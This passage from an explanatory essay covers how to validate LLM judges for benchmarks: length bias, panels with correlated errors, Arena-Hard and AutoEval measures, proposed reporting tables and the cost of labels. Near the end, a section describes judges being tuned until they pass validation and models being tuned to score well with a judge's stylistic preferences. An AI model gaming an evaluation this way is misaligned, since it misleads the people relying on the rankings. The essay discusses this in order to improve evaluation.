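To test when that assumption helps, Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements and padded some with impressive but empty clauses. After correction, five cheap, biased judges found many more of the five best answers, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 50% to 82%. Frontier judges did not improve, and a simulated judge with no bias fell from 86% to 79%. The correction also made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, as the researchers expect when length and quality are correlated.

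A leaderboard that gives each model a single strength score can estimate a length coefficient, because a model's answers vary in length. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.163 on MT-Bench and interprets it as a preference for length regardless of quality. That interpretation is too strong, because a model's longer answers may also be its better ones. To find out, Xu and colleagues suggest showing the judge the same content at two lengths, or checking on ten or more items with trusted labels whether correcting for length improves the results.

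### Do panels avoid the choice?

A builder can combine several judges instead of choosing one. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for this by testing a panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, three small models from different developers. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4, and its ranking of models had a Kendall's tau of 0.78 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4's ranking. On multi-step questions, the panel's errors in estimating each model's accuracy also varied less from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

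Averaging works by cancelling independent errors. If k judges are about equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, on items with 100 human labels each. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges like them could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench's pairs of answers:

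| Dataset | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. Mixing developers barely helped either, since the error correlation on MNLI was 0.39 between judges from different developers and 0.44 between judges from the same one. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 32% of the MNLI items, they were wrong 9% of the time.

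These results are consistent with the earlier case for panels. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. Finding the best single judge takes human labels, and a builder who has them will often do better with that judge than with a panel. If no labels are available, the builder can use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a poor judge.

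Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two effective votes. That sounds worse than it should, because by the same formula ten human labels drawn at random were worth only 4.0 to 5.8, as some items are ambiguous and people disagree about them. The same judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely the panel's votes matched the full spread of human labels. Li, Yu and Li also improved small panels by replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 points, and some of that gain may be luck, given how many panels they could choose from.

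For rankings, the direction of the shared errors matters more than their number. When a panel averages its members' verdicts, its shift is the average of their shifts, so it removes favouritism only if those shifts are in different directions. Judges A and B together would have a shift of 8.25 points, just enough to overturn the rival's 8-point lead, so adding A, the more accurate judge, to B would make the ranking wrong.

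Some shared errors don't affect how judges rank models. The three-model jury in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) was consistently stricter than panels of doctors, but equal strictness towards every model would not change the ranking. Other shared errors help particular models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared mistakes lead judges to overrate models weaker than themselves. Models from different companies share mistakes too. Ding found 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected by chance. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of automated judge.

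Agreement among the judges on a panel does not show that they are right, either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than the human annotators did, yet the best of them had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores.

### One score or several minimums?

A builder with ten candidate judges and six measures will probably want to combine the measures into one score. A single score makes it possible to choose a judge and lets a great strength make up for a small weakness, but the result depends on the weights. The formula 1 − |Φ|/2 puts the Favi-Score Φ on the same scale as accuracy, and gives A 55% and B 95%. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 82.5 to 70. With 80% of the weight on accuracy, A scores higher, by 79 to 75. The two judges tie when accuracy has a weight of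 about 73%, and there is no general reason to prefer a weight above or below that.

A combined score makes more sense when its formula comes from the judge's purpose. The shift combines accuracy and favouritism in the units that decide a ranking. Recovery does the same for selection, because it counts how much quality each wrong choice loses, and neither score can replace the other. If every wrong choice loses the same amount of quality, A's recovery between two answers is 70% and B's is 40%.

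The argument for separate minimums is that some faults should rule a judge out however good it is otherwise. A judge that calls nearly everything a tie will score very well on bias, and an average could hide its failure to tell answers apart. This is why *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* recommends reporting bias, lost distinctions, ties and cost together. The drawback is that the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and a long list of them can reject every candidate. If the builder requires at least 80% accuracy and a shift of at most 5 points, both A and B fail, although each is usable for one of the jobs.

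It seems best to set minimums only for faults that would defeat the purpose, then choose among the remaining judges by the measure closest to that purpose. For the app, that measure is accuracy on answers to the same prompt, and for the leaderboard it is the shift.

Checking the shift takes many human labels, however. With 200 human-labelled comparisons, the 95% range around B's 3-point shift is about ±15 points, so the builder could not reliably tell B from A. Showing that B's shift is under 5 points would take about 11,500 labels, and with that many the builder could measure the two models' margin to within 2 points from human votes alone. A strict limit on the shift is therefore worth checking only if the result carries over to many later comparisons. When the models are further apart, a looser limit is enough and takes far fewer labels to check.

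## What benchmark builders report, and what a fuller standard would require

To choose between judges like A and B, a builder has to know how often each one errs and which models its errors help. Published validation usually covers only how often a judge errs. Norman and colleagues list RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, and CodeJudgeBench, a test of judges of computer code, among recent benchmarks that still use raw agreement as their main measure. Builders have disclosed more about Arena-Hard and AutoEval, two leaderboards that rank models automatically.

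### Arena-Hard's three measures

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced Arena-Hard in April 2024 in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. GPT-4-Turbo judged each model's answers to 500 hard prompts against GPT-4's answers, rating each pair in both orders on a five-level scale. Testing one model required 1,000 verdicts and cost about $25. The three measures LMSYS used to check the benchmark are still useful, though the models are long obsolete.

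Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. LMSYS computed the intervals by bootstrapping the verdicts 100 times, each time drawing a new set at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every score.

The second measure, agreement with confidence intervals, uses only the pairs of models that Chatbot Arena's human votes can separate. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark separates the two models in the same order as the votes, −1 if it separates them in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark's confidence intervals for them overlap. The agreement score is the average over these pairs.

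The Brier score measures how well a benchmark predicts the human ranking of each pair of models. The bootstrapped scores give a probability p that the first model of a pair is better, and the Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across pairs, where o is 1 if the human ranking puts that model ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while forecasting 50% for every pair would score 0.25.

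| Benchmark and judge | Separability | Agreement | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo | 87.4% | 89.1% | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude 3 Opus | 83.7% | 66.7% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 83.2% | 81.2% | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| MT-Bench | 22.6% | 26.1% | 0.91 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench looks as good as AlpacaEval by Spearman's correlation, which ignores the intervals, but nearly useless by the agreement score. Neither figure describes it well. The test covered 20 models, which form 190 pairs, and MT-Bench separated 43 of them. All four agreement scores are consistent with human votes having separated 165 pairs. MT-Bench's score of 26.1% then means that it agreed with the human votes on 43 pairs, so it must have been right about every pair it separated. That probably explains why its Brier score is better than AlpacaEval's, even though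 it left most pairs unresolved.

The same arithmetic shows a large difference in how often the two Arena-Hard judges were confidently wrong. Claude 3 Opus separated 159 pairs, at least 134 of them among the 165, and its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 110. It was therefore confidently wrong on 12 to 24 pairs, while GPT-4-Turbo was confidently wrong on at most nine. Their separability differs by less than four points because separability doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that ranked models alphabetically would separate every pair. Publishing the counts of right, wrong and unresolved pairs would be more informative than averaging them into one score.

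LMSYS also published several smaller tests. Three runs of the judge on the same GPT-3.5 Turbo answers gave scores between 22.8 and 23.1. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo to be detailed raised its score from 23 to 30 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and from 28 to 41 with Claude. Telling it to be chatty also made its answers longer but hardly changed its score, so length alone doesn't explain the higher scores.

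The evidence of favouritism was weaker. LMSYS warned that the GPT-4 judge may have favoured GPT-4 models, and that Claude seemed to favour Claude's answers. Switching the judge from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude raised the scores of three Claude models by 11 to 17 points, but it raised those of two unrelated open models, Yi-34B and Starling, by 24 and 22. Every score was a win rate against GPT-4, so a judge that simply rated GPT-4's answers lower, without favouring Claude's, would have raised almost every other model's score. Comparing each model's score with human votes on the same answers would have helped to settle whether the judges favoured their own models.

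A later critique, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), found that many judges don't follow their scoring instructions. It proposes measuring schematic adherence, or how well a judge's scores on separate criteria account for its overall verdict. If a judge rates one answer higher on every criterion and then picks the other, something outside the instructions determined the verdict. The paper argues that Bradley–Terry scores can hide this problem by turning such verdicts into a neat ranking.

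### AutoEval

In 2026 Arena began to publish automatic scores for new models, called AutoEval, so that users don't have to wait for votes. AutoEval doesn't use a prompted LLM judge. Arena trained a reward model on millions of human votes, and reports that it predicts people's preferences on text 8–10% more accurately than frontier LLM judges do. Scoring a new model takes four steps:

1. Arena samples real prompts and answers from its live comparisons.
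2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answers replace one side of each comparison.
3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability that people would prefer the new one.
4. Arena combines these probabilities with the human votes on other models to compute a score.

To validate the method, Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The rank correlation with the eventual human scores was above 0.98. A high correlation is easy to get when the models differ widely, as MT-Bench shows, so accuracy at each size of score gap is more useful. Across more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better of two models over 90% of the time when their human scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when they differed by more than 15. When the scores were within 5 points of each other, the human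 votes couldn't separate the models either.

These gaps are small. On Arena's scale, a 15-point lead means people prefer the stronger model about 52% of the time. The reward model's perfect accuracy on gaps above 15 points also limits how much it can favour any developer, since a 30-point bias, for example, would have reversed the order of some of those models.

The reward model could still have a smaller bias toward one developer's models, since Arena doesn't report errors by developer. If it overrated one company's models by 8 points, it would tend to reverse only the pairs in which a rival leads by less than 8, and the published accuracy figures cover only gaps of 10 points or more. Arena has the data to check for this and could publish, for each developer, the average difference between the AutoEval scores and the human scores that later replaced them.

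### Proposed protocols

Norman and colleagues end their audit of 21 judges with a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol, a list of five things to do before using a judge:

1. Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main one.
2. Show the judge every pair in both orders and report its position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that it can't return a stored verdict, and report its repeatability.
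4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This takes little extra work, because public benchmarks already supply the human labels. It would identify a judge like Llama 3.3 70B, which did well on preferences but badly on correctness. The fifth item is oddly limited, though, because severe position bias is a problem at any level of repeatability, and the item does not cover a judge with a repeatability of 0.90.

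The larger gap is that none of the five items shows which system a judge's errors favor. The agreement figures would barely separate the two judges in the opening example. Public labels can't fill the gap because they cover older models' answers, not those of the models on the builder's own leaderboard.

Google's guidance has a similar gap. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google outlined in October 2026. In the first part, a team has the judge score the same output several times and calculates the variance. High variance suggests that the scoring instructions are too vague.

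The second part compares the judge with human experts, using chance-corrected measures such as kappa, because a lenient judge can look accurate when most outputs are good. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that 14 models acting as judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of wrong ones. If 90% of the outputs in a test are correct, a judge with those rates agrees with the experts 89% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.25.

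Google's third part uses several judges. Each can score a single criterion, such as accuracy or tone, so that good formatting doesn't raise the score for everything else. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for scoring criteria separately, because it found that judges are almost always more lenient about a rule when they check it as part of a longer list. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged an answer about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old for breaking a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the whole rulebook. But stricter verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, and they change a ranking only if they affect some models more than others.

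Google also recommends checking the same output with at least two models and looking for disagreement, which can reveal a problem without immediate human review. But judges share many of their errors, so agreement between two of them is only weak evidence that they are right. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports better results from using human labels than from combining models. A regression correction based on five human-labelled datasets cut the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best combination of the 14 models.

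### Official guidance

Government guidance on judges is still general. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. The accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them, and reporting the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on that draft and deals with judges directly. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network's main advice on judges is to check their verdicts against human ones on a representative sample. It also suggests using several judges or scoring rubrics, computing agreement between raters, and applying prediction-powered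 inference, a method for combining judge verdicts with human labels. It advises evaluators to keep complete logs of the judge's work and to record the version and provider of the model under test, along with all settings.

The document sets no minimum level of agreement and includes no test of whether errors favour a particular system. It recommends using the same graders for every model, so that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how graders treated them. Using one judge throughout is sensible but doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Fiedler's judge, for instance, passed a far larger share of Qwen's correct answers than of Gemma's.

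### A reporting table

The following table combines these proposals with the measures in earlier sections. It isn't an existing standard. All the figures for accuracy and favouritism can come from one set of human-labelled comparisons, drawn at random from the benchmark's own prompts and models.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Human labels needed | What it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-level sign accuracy, with kappa | Share of comparisons with the same verdict from judge and people, counting ties | About 400 for a range of ±5 points | A judge that is often wrong, or looks accurate only because it is lenient |
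| System-level sign accuracy | Counts of right, wrong and unresolved winners, over pairs that people can separate | About 200 per pair to separate leads above 12 points | Wrong winners |
| Favouritism per system, with intervals | Judge's margin minus the human margin against each opponent, added up and divided by the number of systems | About 1,000 per system for ±3.5 points; each label counts for two systems | Models that the judge's errors help or hurt |
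| Own-developer preference | Average favouritism towards the developer's models minus the average for the others, then the same for a second judge | None for the difference between the two judges | A judge that favours related models |
| Order test | Share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places, and the direction of the changes | None | Position bias |
| Length and format tests | Share of verdicts that change when only length or layout changes, in each direction | A few, to confirm that the edits left quality unchanged | Tastes that could favour a model with a certain style |
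| Repeatability | Share of verdicts that stay the same in an identical run | None | Random changes, which the other tests could mistake for bias |
| Smallest gap the judge can resolve | Smallest human lead at which the judge should pick the right winner 95% of the time | The same labels as for favouritism | Rankings finer than the judge can support |

The builder should also state how the benchmark treats ties, since that choice alone changed agreement by 17 points in the opening example. The Favi-Score doesn't need its own row because readers can calculate it for any pair by dividing the shift in the margin by the judge's error rate, provided the builder publishes both.

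Favouritism is reported per system because measuring it per pair requires many labels. With 200 labels, the estimated shift for a single pair is uncertain by about ±9 points. Combining a system's results against all its opponents narrows this to ±3.5 points, but hides any bias that appears against only one opponent.

A benchmark builder can test a judge for own-developer preference by comparing it with a second judge. Each judge's favouritism is its margin for the developer's models minus the human margin, so the human margin cancels when the builder subtracts one judge's favouritism from the other's. The builder can therefore measure the difference on every comparison in the benchmark without human labels. Han and Kim's data allowed this kind of check, which showed that Claude Haiku shared most of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google's models. The second judge should come from a developer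 with no models on the leaderboard. Even then, the check will miss a bias that both judges share.

### The table for an invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark compares six models from three developers on 1,000 prompts. Oak and Elm come from the judge's developer, and Pine, Fir, Yew and Lime come from the other two developers. People label 200 comparisons for each of the 15 pairs of models, or 3,000 in total.

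| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Sample-level sign accuracy | 70% (68% to 72%), kappa 0.53 |
| System-level sign accuracy | 9 right, 0 wrong, 0 unresolved; people could not separate the other 6 pairs |
| Favouritism, in points of margin (±3.5 each) | Oak +5, Elm +3, Pine −1, Fir −1, Yew −3, Lime −3 |
| Own-developer preference | +6 points (±3.3) compared with people; +4 (±1.5) compared with a second judge |
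| Order test | 8% of verdicts change: 5% towards the first answer, 3% towards the second |
| Format test | Turning the losing answer into a bulleted list reverses a net 5% of verdicts in its favour |
| Length test | No clear preference |
| Repeatability | 97% |
| Smallest gap the judge can resolve | 8 points |

A builder who reported only the second row could advertise 100% system-level accuracy, but in all nine of that row's pairs, human raters preferred one system by more than about 12 points. Between Oak and Yew, the judge's errors shift the margin toward Oak by 5 − (−3) = 8 points. If people preferred Yew by 5 points, we would expect the judge to put Oak ahead by 3.

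The format test helps explain the judge's lean towards Oak and Elm. If these two models use lists 40 percentage points more often than the others, the judge's preference for lists gives them about 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. The second judge also favours them by 2 points, perhaps for the same reason. The other 4 points of the first judge's lean look more like a preference for the developer's own models, although some other feature of the models' style could also explain them.

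The last row combines two kinds of error:

smallest gap = 1.645 × √(b² + s²).

Here b is the typical difference in favouritism between two systems, and s is the standard error of the judge's margin due to the limited number of prompts. With a multiplier of 1.645, the judge picks the right winner 95% of the time if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. The typical difference in the table is 4.6 points, but removing the part due to chance in the human labels leaves b at about 3.8. With 1,000 prompts, s is 2.7, which gives a gap of about 8 points.

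More prompts would barely help. With unlimited prompts, s would fall to zero, but the smallest gap would still be about 6 points. The leaderboard should therefore show models closer than 8 points as tied, even if the usual confidence intervals, which reflect only the number of prompts, put one of them clearly ahead.

### The cost of human labels

At an assumed price of $2 each, the 3,000 labels would cost $6,000, which may be more than most builders can afford. The judge's verdicts would cost much less. Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Flash with a combination of bias remedies agreed with the reference 71% of the time, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same remedies reached 69.5% at about $0.015. At those prices, judging all 15,000 comparisons in both orders would cost about $30 with Gemini or $450 with Claude.

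As with the two models in the previous section, this many human labels could replace the judge. By the same 95% standard, the 3,000 labels would be enough to distinguish models about 6 points apart, a slightly smaller gap than the judge can detect. For a single ranking of six models, the builder should publish the human results and use the judge, if at all, only to make them more precise.

Builders who can't afford the labels can still report order effects, format effects, repeatability and the comparison with a second judge. Measuring these takes a few extra runs.

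Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, guidance from Google's browser team, suggests speeding up labelling by having an LLM write the first labels and experts check and correct them. However, experts may accept a doubtful label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The human reference labels are then biased towards the LLM's, and a judge based on the same model will look better than it is. A safer shortcut in the same guide is to have a second expert check a small subset of the first expert's labels. If the two disagree, they fix the instructions before labelling any more.

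### Judges that are retired within months

Developers replace their models so often that a careful validation can soon be out of date. The human labels can be reused, though, because they are verdicts on pairs of answers and don't depend on which judge the builder tests. A builder who stores the answers and labels can run a new judge on them and fill in the whole table again, paying only for the model calls.

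The builder should do this even when the new judge is a more capable version of the old one. In Han and Kim's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked models less accurately than the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Regularly running the judge on the same stored comparisons would also show whether a provider has changed it without changing its name, a risk Norman and colleagues point out.

The labels become outdated because they describe the answers of models that people will stop using. Human tastes also change, and Arena says it has to keep adapting its reward model to recent votes. A builder could replace part of the labelled set each time new models join the leaderboard, and keep the rest so that old and new judges can be compared.

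### Tuning a judge to pass

Any published standard gives builders a reason to adjust the judge, perhaps unintentionally, until the table looks good. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* recommends refining a judge's prompt until its verdicts consistently match human ones, then testing it on new inputs. The second step is essential because an accuracy of 70% measured on 200 labels has a standard error of about 3 points. A builder who tries 20 equally good prompts and reports the best result could overstate the judge's accuracy by up to 6 points.

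The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in adjusting an evaluation. As a starting point, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the items and keeping the rest for the final result. For a judge, it would be better to hold out whole models as well as prompts. Otherwise, tuning could remove the judge's favouritism towards Oak and Elm but not towards the developer's next model. Arena's test on models released after the training data ended is a good example of holding out models.

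Model developers can also tune their models to score well with the judge. Keeping the prompts private makes this harder, and newer arrangements may help. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models. But secrecy doesn't fix a biased judge, because a model that already writes in the style the judge favours will benefit whether or not its developer has seen the test.

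### New models with no human votes

A leaderboard is most useful on the day a model comes out, before anyone has voted on its answers, so some researchers have designed checks that need no human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SAGE, which tests whether a judge's preference within each pair of answers is stable and whether its preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge that fails is unreliable, but passing is no evidence of fairness, because a judge that always picks the longer answer would pass both tests perfectly.

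DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) go further in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, with a six-stage procedure that they tried on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. After defining what to measure, they looked for missing or constant scores, compared three local judges with two commercial ones, tested for own-family bias against a control judge, and checked whether the choice of model depended on the judge. The sixth stage, comparison with experts, is only proposed. The procedure helped find faults, including answers that had been cut off. One of the two models being compared led on 29 of 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the difference never met the procedure's standard for a clear result.

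Some of its rules are too easy to pass with little data. A local judge stays in if the confidence interval for its difference from the commercial judges includes zero, and a judge counts as biased only if an interval excludes zero. Fewer test items make the intervals wider, so more judges would pass in a smaller study. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that finding no difference doesn't prove that the judges are equivalent. A better rule for favouritism would require the whole interval to lie within a limit set in advance, such as ±5 points. Only Pine and Fir would pass that rule in the invented benchmark.
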